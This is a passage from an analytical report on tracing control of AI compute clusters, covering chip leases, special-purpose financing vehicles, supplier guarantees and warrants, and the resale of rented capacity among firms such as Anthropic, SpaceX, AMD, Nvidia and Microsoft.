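| Anthropic defaults and Broadcom takes over the chip lease | AI XPV still owns them, and Broadcom becomes the tenant | Fluidstack remains the tenant |
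| Anthropic defaults and Broadcom arranges a sale | The buyer owns them, and must either reach terms with Fluidstack or move them | Fluidstack remains the tenant |
| Fluidstack defaults and Google assumes the building lease | Anthropic still rents them | Google becomes the tenant |
| Fluidstack defaults and Google funds a termination payment | Anthropic still rents them but may need somewhere else to put them | The project company can look for a new tenant |

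A default can therefore leave different companies in control of the racks and the building. It could also trigger both chains at once. If Anthropic ran out of money, it would stop paying both Fluidstack and AI XPV, and Fluidstack might then miss its own rent. Broadcom could end up with the chip lease and Google with the building leases. Broadcom sells chips and would probably want another company to use the racks. Google would be an obvious candidate because it already trains its own models on TPUs. A gigawatt of computing power could then pass from one leading developer to another without the racks being moved.

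Neither Broadcom nor Epoch AI gives a timetable for any of this. Anthropic's engineers might still have access to the machines for days or weeks after the missed payment, while the lenders, Broadcom and a possible buyer argued over what to do next. During that time, regardless of the lease terms, an official with an urgent order would have to deal with whoever could log in or cut the power.

Control of a cluster can also change when the tenant has paid every bill. In November 2026 the analyst Patience noted that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline. If Anthropic leaves, the capacity may go to another user or never be built. An official who had listed it under Anthropic in October would then have to find out whether it was built and who was using it.

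### SpaceX's two kinds of lessor

SpaceX also leases AI chips through financing vehicles, but the guarantee works differently. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* summarizes a February 2026 deal in which a new SPV, VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC, bought $5.4 billion of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) and leased them to SpaceX for five years. Investors led by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners put in $1.9 billion, and lenders led by Apollo provided the other $3.5 billion at 7.375 percent. The lease is "triple-net", which normally means the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent.

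SpaceX, which had just acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, itself guarantees the lease. The guarantee gives an investigator no new name, since it leads back to the company that rents the chips. It also means that no supplier has agreed to take over the lease. If SpaceX stopped paying, the vehicle and its lenders would have the strongest claim to the GPUs and would need to find someone able to run them.

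SpaceX already had a Valor lease before the February 2026 purchase. The Information reported that SpaceX recorded it as $4.5 billion of debt on its balance sheet at the end of 2025. That lease probably belongs to an earlier vehicle, as the "2" in the later one's name suggests. Holding chips in a separate company therefore does not always keep the debt off the lessee's balance sheet.

Valor's chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, as SpaceX has disclosed. A lessor's records are useful to an overseer partly because the lessor is a different company from the one running the machines. Here the two are close enough that an official should look for another source, such as the lenders.

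SpaceX signed a much larger lease on December 1 and disclosed it three days later in a Form 8-K, the notice that US public companies file after a major event. An entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to about $51.3 billion of GPU equipment and lease it to SpaceX in batches (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*). Apollo was on the lenders' side in the February deal, but here its affiliate manages the entity that owns the equipment. The name "Apollo" in a note about a SpaceX cluster is therefore ambiguous unless the note also gives the role.

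Before the lessor buys a batch of equipment costing $1 billion, SpaceX pays 15 percent, or $150 million, as initial rent. The lessor finances the remaining $850 million. Each quarter SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of that, about $44.7 million, plus interest at an average rate of about 8.28 percent a year. Interest is charged on the unpaid balance, so the first quarter's interest is about $17.6 million and the total payment is about $62 million. Later payments shrink as the balance falls. After 19 quarters, or four and three-quarter years, SpaceX has repaid the $850 million with interest and can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

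The Apollo-managed company will hold legal title for about five years and is unlikely to keep the machines after that. Second Order by TKN describes the lease as ownership in installments. SpaceX can't easily end the lease early, because it would have to pay the whole outstanding balance plus compensation to the lessor. A register of legal owners would show a change of owner around 2032, when SpaceX buys the first batches, but this wouldn't change who runs the machines. Neither Broadcom nor Epoch AI mentions a nominal purchase price for Anthropic's racks, so where those racks will go after five years is less certain.

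The December trace does not reach a specific building because SpaceX, which will choose the data centers, did not name them in the filing. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing equipment installed at the end of September, so it could use existing sites as well as new ones. Different batches may go to different places. Each batch has its own lease schedule, and the first is expected to start in the first half of 2027. Those schedules are the documents most likely to link particular machines to an address.

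The number of chips is also missing, as Faisal (2026) confirms in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo*. Faisal reports that the equipment will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, but according to Second Order by TKN, SpaceX did not name the chip maker in the filing. Anyone estimating the number of chips from the price should therefore treat the chip model as unconfirmed.

The reported totals of $40 billion, $44 billion and $51.3 billion most likely describe one lot of machines, so adding them up to more than $135 billion would count the same purchase three times. In October SpaceX signed a commitment letter that The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) covered as a $40 billion deal. The letter was an earlier version of the December lease, with smaller quarterly payments and no initial rent. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3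 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) compares the December lease with "a previously priced $44 billion financing" involving Apollo and Goldman Sachs. The $44 billion is probably the borrowed part of the same purchase, since 85 percent of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion.

Tracing a cluster to SpaceX does not necessarily identify the developer using it. SpaceX trains its own models, but it also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, in deals that PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) valued at about $26 billion a year. Until SpaceX says which machines serve which customer, knowing that it rents the new GPUs is not enough to tell who will run jobs on them.

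### Chips that change owner where they stand

Anthropic and SpaceX lease new equipment, while Amazon has reportedly discussed leasing chips it already runs. ServerNews' *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon was in talks to transfer about $8 billion of Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to an SPV and rent them back. Outside investors would fund the SPV, mostly through debt, and Amazon would hold no stake in it. The reports describe talks, so an official should not yet record a new owner for the chips.

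If the deal goes ahead, legal title will pass to another company, but Amazon's staff will presumably keep running the same machines in the same rooms for the same customers. An investigator who checked the owner before and after would see an unfamiliar company in Amazon's place and might suspect that control had changed, when Amazon had only raised money.

The Amazon talks also show why finding the owner of chips is different from finding a cluster. The chips are in more than a dozen data centers across five states, including Nevada and Virginia. If each chip costs $60,000 to $70,000, $8 billion would buy between 114,000 and 133,000 of them, or an average of at most roughly 10,000 per site. The SPV would own many chips but perhaps no complete cluster, because each building could also hold chips that Amazon still owned. The reports say that Amazon bought or leased the chips, so another company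 may currently own some of them. Before selling a leased chip to the SPV, Amazon would have to acquire title or get the current owner's agreement.

A government counting concentrations of computing power should therefore start with the site and the network, then ask who owns each group of machines. Starting with the SPV would turn up a portfolio spread over several states, much of it connected to chips that the SPV doesn't own.

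### Who gets to read the paperwork

Epoch AI argues persuasively that these vehicles make the financing clearer. Because AI XPV holds the racks, the lease and the debt in one company, lenders know exactly what they have a claim on and who gets paid first. Broadcom knows when its guarantee begins and the most it can cost. A company that buys chips with cash from its profits doesn't have to draw up such an arrangement. It can report the chips only as part of a total for property and equipment, and there may be no lender asking for a list of them.

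Financing a cluster through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) produces more paperwork than buying it with cash, but that doesn't necessarily make the cluster easier for an official to trace. A company that buys its chips with cash and runs them itself is owner, tenant and operator at once, so an official needs far fewer documents to identify it. Financing through an SPV divides these roles among different parties and creates the contracts an official then needs to work out who holds each one.

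The larger difficulty is access, because the contracts are written for the people whose money is at risk, and the public sees only what securities law requires companies to disclose or what they choose to publicize. AI XPV's lenders know who the "customer" is, but readers of Broadcom's quarterly report had to find Anthropic's name in a press release. SpaceX disclosed the interest rate on its new lease to two decimal places but named none of the buildings. Rijo found that large parts of the contracts Anthropic filed with the SEC were blacked out, including the price of each unit of chips, under a rule that lets companies withhold details they treat as confidential and not material to investors. Officials may still need those details to estimate the size of a cluster.

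A regulator with a legal right to the full documents should be able to compile a running inventory from the requests for money, since each of the roughly 16 releases to AI XPV follows a delivery of racks. It could get addresses from the building leases and learn from the guarantees who can take over after a default. It would have to send its questions to whoever manages the vehicle, since such companies typically have no employees.

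Even the complete file would probably not show which computing jobs were run, because lenders can judge whether Anthropic will pay its rent without knowing whether a rack is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. An official who needs that information has to get it from Anthropic or from measurements that Fluidstack makes at the site.

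## Judging what a supplier's money buys

Chip suppliers often help pay for their customers' clusters. A supplier may own shares in the customer, guarantee its rent, or rent some of the chips itself. An official who finds Nvidia or its main rival in AI chips, AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), in a cluster's contracts has to work out whether the money gives the supplier any say over what the cluster trains.

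A supplier's money usually buys influence over a customer, not operational control. The supplier can cut the price of its chips, deliver them sooner, reward the customer for choosing them over a rival's, or ask how the customer uses them. Suppose a supplier has invested $10 billion in a developer whose engineers start training a model the supplier considers reckless. The supplier can complain, vote its shares if they carry votes, and slow next year's deliveries. It can't stop the training unless a contract gives it that right or its own staff operate the machines.

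### Buying shares in a customer

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI would treat Nvidia as a preferred partner for computing and networking, and the companies would coordinate their product plans. Reuters reported that Nvidia would receive nonvoting shares. The plan would have given Nvidia strong influence over which chips OpenAI bought, but no vote on how OpenAI used them.

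A letter of intent sets out a plan but usually doesn't bind either side to it. That November Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion, as part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. That works out to about 3.6 percent of the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the next month that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion. Lists of AI deals that still show a $100 billion Nvidia stake in OpenAI are out of date.

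AMD also invests in its customers. In July 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the company (James 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027. Because most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares with almost no votes, AMD's investment is unlikely to give it much say over Anthropic's research. In October AMD committed $1 billion to a share offering by Meta (Lilly 2026, *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*), which is too small a sum to give it any power over a company of Meta's size.

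An official who finds a supplier among a developer's shareholders needs to know the size of its stake, whether its shares carry votes, whether it can appoint or send someone to the board, and whether the developer needs its consent for any decisions. A supplier with 3 percent and a veto over new computing contracts could have more influence than one with 15 percent and no veto.

### Giving shares to a customer

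AMD's largest deals work in the opposite direction, because the customer ends up owning part of the supplier. In October 2025 AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. In the warrant's text, included in its *Form 8-K* (2025), AMD describes it as an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases. The two companies also agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes, which is a fair description because OpenAI pays for the chips in cash and gets some of the value back in shares.

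OpenAI has to clear three hurdles to collect the shares:

1. **Purchases.** The first batch, or tranche, vests (becomes earned) after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips. All 160 million shares vest only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts.
2. **Share price.** AMD's shares must reach a series of price targets, rising to $600 for the final tranche, and meet other performance thresholds.
3. **Exercise conditions.** OpenAI must meet further "technical and commercial conditions" before it can buy the shares it has earned.

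AMD issued Meta a very similar warrant in February 2026. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows one difference that could help an official trace chips.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and price | 160 million at $0.01 | 160 million at $0.01 |
| Binding purchase | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| First tranche vests | After delivery of 1 gigawatt | On shipment of 1 gigawatt |
| Purchases needed for all shares | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
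| Highest share-price target | $600 | $600 |
| Purchases through third parties | Count | Count if made solely for Meta or its affiliates |
| Expires | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

Each customer has a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt, so the 6 gigawatts in the headlines are a ceiling.

### What the warrants would be worth in full

AMD had about 1,630.6 million shares outstanding on April 29, 2026 (AMD, 2026). Exercising a warrant creates new shares, which count in both the numerator and the denominator when calculating ownership. If OpenAI alone exercised its warrant in full, it would own 160 ÷ (1,630.6 + 160), or about 8.9 percent of AMD. If Meta also exercised its warrant in full, each company would own about 8.2 percent, and together they would own 320 ÷ 1,950.6, or about 16.4 percent.

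OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for its 160 million shares. They would be worth about $77 billion at the November 3 price of about $484 given in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI can also avoid paying cash through a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up $1.6 million worth of shares, about 3,300 at that price, and keeps the rest.

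AMD redacted the vesting schedule, so the size of each tranche is secret. If OpenAI received a sixth of the shares for each gigawatt it bought, the first gigawatt would bring it about 26.7 million shares, or 1.6 percent of AMD. But the tranches may be unequal, so people outside the deal cannot calculate OpenAI's stake from its purchases and must wait for AMD or OpenAI to report it.

The stake is still zero, since AMD reported that no shares under either warrant had vested by September 26, 2026. It had begun shipping MI450 chips, though, and took a $1.1 billion non-cash charge for the two warrants that quarter. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, explains that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its own share price, so the reported cost of the deals rises when AMD's shares do. AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when the customers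 will receive shares.

Meta does not get its AMD shares for free just because AMD's price passed $600 by early October. It also has to buy the 6 gigawatts and meet the other conditions. The investment site Insider Monkey had asked whether the price alone was enough (*AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*). By early November, the price had fallen back below $600. Whether a brief rise is enough to meet a target probably depends on terms that AMD has not published.

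### What AMD gets for its warrants

The warrants make it costly for a customer to change suppliers, but they give AMD no right to choose or stop the customer's jobs. Suppose OpenAI had bought 5 gigawatts and needed one more. Nvidia would have to beat AMD's price and also make up for the AMD shares OpenAI would forgo. AMD can increase the pressure by ending the supply agreement "for cause", which cancels any shares OpenAI has not yet earned or cannot yet exercise. The definition of "cause" is therefore important, but the warrant does not give one.

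Even the influence over the choice of chip may be modest, because the incentives are only a discount for a customer that would have bought AMD chips anyway. Colliander quotes the analyst Bob O'Donnell, who thinks the incentives played a role in some of the sales but gives more weight to pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia.

Customers also influence their suppliers. OpenAI and AMD agreed to share technical expertise to improve their product roadmaps, and AMD describes "deep roadmap alignment" with Meta. OpenAI gets no vote at AMD until it exercises the warrant, but as a very large customer it can already help decide what AMD's next chips do well. This might worry other AMD customers, such as Anthropic, which plans to run its models on AMD chips. OpenAI and Meta, two of Anthropic's competitors, could one day together own a sixth of AMD. That stake would give them a say in the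 company that Anthropic lacked, though not control of it.

Other chip companies besides AMD have paid customers in this way. Colliander reports that Cerebras granted OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

### The purchase records behind a warrant

AMD's warrants are most useful to an official for a side effect, the purchase records AMD has to keep. To know when a tranche has vested, AMD has to count the gigawatts OpenAI has bought, including those bought on its behalf by cloud companies ("Authorized Purchasers" in the warrant). A list of these companies would connect machines registered to unfamiliar companies with the developer they were bought for.

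Meta's list would be more reliable than OpenAI's, because a third party's purchase counts only if it is for the "sole benefit" of Meta or its affiliates. AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant has no such phrase, so a cloud company could perhaps buy chips that count toward OpenAI's total and rent some of them to others, unless the unpublished terms forbid it.

A deal between OpenAI and the neocloud TensorWave shows how much the public has to guess without this list. In November 2026, TensorWave announced that OpenAI had reserved 457 megawatts of dedicated AMD capacity for six years. TensorWave described this as roughly 8 percent of the 6-gigawatt program, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), the companies have not disclosed whether the capacity counts toward the 6 gigawatts, which sites will host it, or how many chips it involves.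 Adding the 457 megawatts to the 6 gigawatts may therefore count the same chips twice. AMD presumably knows whether the capacity counts, since it decides how many shares OpenAI has earned.

Most of the capacity is also not yet installed. TensorWave has 35 megawatts today and expects to have more than 450 by early 2028. OpenAI's first megawatt is due in 2027.

### Guaranteeing a customer's rent

Broadcom's and Google's guarantees for Anthropic's leased cluster give them a role in running it only if a tenant defaults and they take over a lease.

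Guarantors may also receive shares as a fee. TeraWulf owns the Lake Mariner data center, where Fluidstack rents space for Anthropic. In August 2025, TeraWulf announced that Google would guarantee up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations there. In return, Google received warrants for about 73 million TeraWulf shares, roughly 14 percent of the company. Google is thus compensated in shares for the support it provides, whereas AMD gives away its own shares.

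The 14 percent stake would make Google a part owner of the landlord. It would give Google no vote at Fluidstack or Anthropic, and a minority shareholder of a landlord can't choose what a tenant's computers do. An official who saw "Google, 14 percent" in a file on Lake Mariner might reasonably mistake the stake for partial control of the cluster. The guarantee matters more than the stake because it could make Google the tenant.

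A guarantee gives the supplier a reason to keep a cluster running. If a government ordered Anthropic to shut down a leased cluster for six months, Anthropic might still owe the rent but would have less revenue to pay it with. Broadcom could then have to cover the lenders' losses. A chip maker that stands to lose billions if a customer fails is less likely to raise an alarm about that customer, which weakens one of the advantages that Sastry and colleagues saw in having so few chip makers.

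### Buying unsold capacity and renting chips back

Nvidia's agreement with the neocloud CoreWeave gives Nvidia a more direct route to control. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia initially valued at $6.3 billion. Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers through April 13, 2032. This reassures CoreWeave's lenders, who worry that the machines may sit idle.

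Suppose an AI developer cancels its contract to use 10,000 of CoreWeave's chips and no other customer wants them. Under its promise to CoreWeave, Nvidia would have to pay for that capacity and could presumably run its own work there. It would then have gone from supplier to user without buying shares or moving any machines. But as long as other customers fill the data center, the promise gives Nvidia no computing power to use. Officials should list Nvidia as a possible future user of CoreWeave's capacity and check periodically whether it has started using it.

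Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave too. In January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of shares, about 23 million at $87.20 each. The companies said Nvidia would also use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings. Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer of last resort. Each role gives it some influence, and CoreWeave would find it hard to refuse a reasonable request from Nvidia. But Nvidia would run its own jobs on CoreWeave's machines only if it bought capacity.

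The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to rent 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a neocloud, for $1.3 billion over four years, and another 8,000 for $200 million. The larger rental comes to $32,500 per chip per year, or about $3.70 an hour. Nvidia had also invested in Lambda.

Nvidia sold the chips and then rented them back, which news coverage treated as another case of circular financing. An official can easily identify the developer as Nvidia, because it trains its own AI models and its researchers choose which jobs run on the rented machines. Renting is the only form of supplier support that regularly comes with operational control, which Nvidia has because it is a customer. A rule that exempted suppliers from reporting because they only sell hardware would not cover these chips.

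### The $500 billion platform

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to help its customers, including leading AI developers and cloud companies, obtain its chips largely with outside investors' money. It signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion "over time" (Nvidia, 2026). Gillespie (2026) reported that the chips would serve as collateral for new debt.

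The $500 billion is a target. When it was announced, the partnerships still needed final agreements, and Fortune (2026) noted that the extent of each deal was unknown. Officials also should not assume that every later loan from one of the six firms belongs to Nvidia's program. For instance, Apollo's part in SpaceX's December lease does not show that the lease belongs to it.

Nvidia describes the platforms as independent and says the financial firms will decide which projects to back. According to Fortune, the structure limits Nvidia's risk and keeps that risk off its balance sheet. If so, Nvidia might have fewer rights over these clusters than Broadcom has over Anthropic's racks, because a company that has guaranteed nothing has no reason to demand the right to take over a lease. But Nvidia has other ties to the financial firms. It is a founding investor in KKR's data-center company, Helix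 Digital Infrastructure, and works with BlackRock through an existing AI infrastructure partnership.

Nvidia says in the announcement that the platforms will enable "usage-linked revenue", so somebody will have to measure how much the machines are used. If Nvidia receives any of that revenue, it will probably want to see the measurements. These might show that 20,000 chips ran at full capacity for 90 days, which would be a strong sign of a large training run, but they wouldn't show which model was being trained. An official would want to know who receives the data and how long they keep it.

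Huang also describes the chips as "transferable across customers and operators", which appeals to lenders because they may have to find a new tenant after a default. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) points out that older Nvidia chips have already shown some value as collateral, but that the plan depends on continued demand for computing power. If demand fell and several borrowers defaulted at once, a few financial firms could be choosing new tenants for a large amount of computing power.

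Nvidia wants the platforms to be repeatable, and contrasts them with the old practice of financing data centers "project by project". Standard contracts would make oversight easier, because a regulator who had read one of a platform's leases would know where to find the tenant, the meter and the takeover rights in the others.

### Whether suppliers govern training

There is a serious case that suppliers are gaining unseen control over training compute. A developer can't train a leading model without a very large cluster, and few developers can pay for one alone. A supplier that provides the chips and arranges the credit therefore helps decide who can train such a model, without having to forbid any training run. It can deliver early to one developer and leave a competitor waiting a year. No public body reviews these choices as decisions about AI safety, and most of the contracts are confidential.

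Supporters of this view, which is close to Yu's, can also cite the FTC's finding that cloud companies obtained rights from their AI partners. If cloud companies could negotiate for such rights, chip makers with tens of billions of dollars to offer might too.

Owning a minority stake or guaranteeing a debt carries no right to direct workloads. OpenAI's warrant to buy AMD shares doesn't let AMD log in to OpenAI's machines, and Broadcom can't choose Anthropic's training data just because it has promised to cover some of Anthropic's rent. Developers that use chips from more than one supplier, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, can also play them off against each other. The cloud companies in the FTC's study had more power over their partners because they ran the data centers those partners used, which most chip makers don't do.

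The reply is right about operational control, since none of the published terms of these deals lets a supplier choose or cancel a paying customer's jobs. But it doesn't address suppliers' real power over who gets a cluster. A regulator who cares which companies can train frontier models should study that power, and would need delivery schedules and credit terms from the suppliers to do so.

The case that hidden governors exist would become much stronger if a confidential contract turned out to limit how a customer may use its chips. Some of the blacked-out pages could contain such a limit.

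### The contract terms that would settle it

| Term | What it could give a supplier | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | A veto over certain kinds of work | AMD did not attach its purchase agreements to the filings that announced the warrants |
| Conditions for exercising a warrant | A way to reward particular uses | AMD calls OpenAI's conditions "technical and commercial" but blacked out the details |
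| Grounds for ending supply | Leverage over a customer that needs more chips | AMD can cancel OpenAI's unearned shares if it ends supply for cause, which the warrant does not define |
| Votes, board seats and consent rights | A say in the customer's major decisions | Reuters reported nonvoting shares in Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI; Anthropic has disclosed its share classes |
| Rights to take over or use capacity | Operational control, usually after a default or when capacity is unsold | Broadcom's and Google's main rights, and the end date of Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave |
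| Reports on usage | Knowledge of when and how heavily a cluster is working | Nvidia mentioned usage-linked revenue but published no contract terms with its August announcement |
| Delivery priority | Power over which developer expands first | Headline quantities and dates, but rarely a supplier's full order of deliveries |

The blacked-out conditions are probably less worrying than they look. Technical conditions in a chip contract are likely to concern things like getting the customer's software to work on the new hardware, and commercial ones payment and volume. AMD also stated in its Meta filing that the information it removed was not material. However, a clause limiting what a customer may train could matter little to AMD's profits and still be very important to a safety regulator.

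A regulator with the power to demand documents should first ask for the purchase agreement, which is the most likely place to find restrictions on use and the definition of "cause". It should then ask for the warrant's unredacted exercise conditions. If neither document mentions the customer's workloads, the regulator can treat the supplier as an influential seller and look elsewhere for the company running the jobs.

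## Finding who uses rented and resold capacity

By May 2026 SpaceX had moved the training of its Grok models out of Colossus 1, its older AI data center in Memphis, and agreed to rent the whole facility to Anthropic. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, all due within the month. The chips stayed in place and no shares changed hands, so a complete ownership record would still have listed Colossus 1 under SpaceX, which no longer trained its models there.

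Renting can also put several companies between the owner and the user, because a customer may resell the capacity it rents. To find the user, an official has to trace each sale in turn and note its date.

### From a bitcoin mine to an AI model

A typical chain starts when a neocloud signs a long contract with a hyperscaler. The neocloud borrows against that contract, buys chips and installs them in a building it leases. The hyperscaler then sells some or all of the capacity to an AI developer.

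Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) describes the first links of such a chain in Ward County, Texas. Ionic Digital owns the site, where it mined bitcoin until late 2025. It leases the site to Nscale Ward County LLC, a subsidiary of the neocloud Nscale, for a term of ten and a half years. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs there and supply the capacity to Microsoft in phases, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent, and Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent.

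Microsoft could run its own models on the chips or sell the capacity. If it sells half to a developer and the companies divide the work in the usual way, each will know a different part of the chain.

| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ionic (landlord) | Its tenant, the site's power use, and Microsoft's right to take over the lease | Who Microsoft's customers are |
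| Nscale (neocloud) | Which machines Microsoft has reserved and how busy they are | Which of those machines the developer uses |
| Microsoft (hyperscaler) | The developer's name and how many chips it has reserved | What the developer's jobs are for |
| Developer | Every job it runs | Who owns the chips or the building |

Ionic, the landlord, can tell from its paperwork that Nscale's customer is Microsoft, because Microsoft has the right to take over the lease. But Ionic has no reason to ask who buys the capacity from Microsoft, and Nscale may have no right to ask.

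This gap could affect a lot of computing power. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so even a complete list of CoreWeave's customers might not show who used most of the capacity it sold. OpenAI has separately committed to buy roughly $22.4 billion of capacity from CoreWeave. If Microsoft also resold CoreWeave capacity to OpenAI, CoreWeave's records would show only the direct purchases under OpenAI's name.

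### One set of chips, four reports

The Ward County chips illustrate Bajarin's warning about counting one cluster four times. Nvidia would report selling 104,000 GPUs, Nscale would report owning 104,000, Microsoft would report contracting for 104,000, and the developer would announce 52,000. Together the four reports would add up to 364,000 GPUs, three and a half times the actual number.

Bajarin recommends sizing the market by owner and tracking consumption separately. An official needs a list of owners to count the chips and a list of users to see who has them. On any given date, the users' total should not exceed the owners'. If the users of these 104,000 chips reported a total of 130,000, one of them would probably be counting capacity it had resold. If they reported 80,000, the other 24,000 chips would be idle or have unreported users. The check only works if Microsoft reports the 52,000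 chips it kept and the 52,000 it resold as separate figures, and names the buyer.

Capacity figures in megawatts can be similarly ambiguous. Ionic's original lease covered 234 megawatts of gross power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Measured AI assumes the site draws 1.4 watts for each watt that reaches the computing equipment, which leaves about 167 megawatts for that equipment. An amendment adds 89 megawatts, which Ionic does not expect to deliver until the second half of 2027. A database can therefore list the same lease as 167, 234 or 323 megawatts.

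Counting capacity by site name can also mislead, because one site can have several users. At Abilene, Texas, the neocloud Crusoe built a campus and sold 92.3 percent of the venture that owns it to the real-estate arm of the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the campus and installs the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft has since signed for 900 megawatts on a second campus there, starting in mid-2027. A record that lists OpenAI as Abilene's only user would then be wrong about 900 of the site's projected 2,100 megawatts.

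### A landlord that competes with its tenants

The chain at Colossus is shorter, but SpaceX competes with its own customers. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Subtracting the 220,000 or so at Colossus 1 leaves roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2, so Anthropic was due to share that site with SpaceX, which was training Grok-5 there at the time.

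Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. SpaceX confirmed the price in its prospectus and Anthropic confirmed it through a spokesperson, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer users.

SpaceX may have been willing to give up Colossus 1 for a technical reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the facility to its other data centers. That would make Colossus 1 a poor choice for a training run spread over several sites, but a developer could still train a model within it. SpaceX's summary of the agreements does not limit Anthropic to inference.

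In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) described Google as the second AI competitor to rent from SpaceX within weeks. According to The Next Web, Google called this bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses.

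If SpaceX failed to deliver all the chips by September 30, Google could end the rental after a one-month grace period or keep the chips that had arrived and pay proportionally less, Virginia Business reported. If 88,000 chips had arrived, the fee would have fallen to $736 million. The rental seems to have gone ahead. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in late November that Anthropic and Google supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk has since said that Google wants more capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026).

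The location of Google's chips is less clear. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) pointed out that if Anthropic and Grok already filled most of the existing gigawatt at Colossus, SpaceX would have to build new capacity for Google. Officials should not assume that all three developers share a building.

The GPUs may also differ. Anthropic pays about $3,850 a month per GPU and Google about $8,360, so Google pays 42 percent of the rent for a quarter of the GPUs in the two deals. The most likely explanation is that the GPUs Google rents are newer and faster. If so, counting GPUs understates Google's share of the computing power.

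Even a publicly named customer can become harder to identify in later documents. SpaceX named Anthropic as a customer in its prospectus, but in its first quarterly results as a public company it listed a buyer responsible for 19.5 percent of revenue only as "Customer B". The Next Web inferred that Customer B was Anthropic (*Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

### How quickly the user could change

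SpaceX gave three accounts of Anthropic's exit terms in quick succession. The original prospectus of May 20, quoted by Willison (2026), let either party leave on 90 days' notice. On May 28, according to Gizmodo, Musk described a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". The amended prospectus allows either party to give 90 days' notice only after the first three months. Those two periods add up to about 180 days, so Musk may have meant the amended terms, but taken literally, his version would give Anthropic about 270 days.

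All three versions are out of date because the later amendment rules out notice until January and March 2027. Only the signed contract and its latest amendment are reliable sources.

After December 31, 2026, Google and SpaceX can each give 90 days' notice to end their agreement. If SpaceX gave both customers notice as early as possible, it would have all of the roughly 435,000 GPUs back by about the end of June 2027. A register of owners would not show this change in who uses the GPUs.

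SpaceX is unlikely to take the capacity back while the rentals supply so much of its revenue, but it has deliberately kept the option open. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that it "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce. SpaceX also told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects. The stated end dates in 2029 are therefore weak evidence of who will be using the chips that year. In June, Cape Fear Advisors read the terms as firmly committing the customers to at most $9 billion of the roughly $75 billion in the two contracts.

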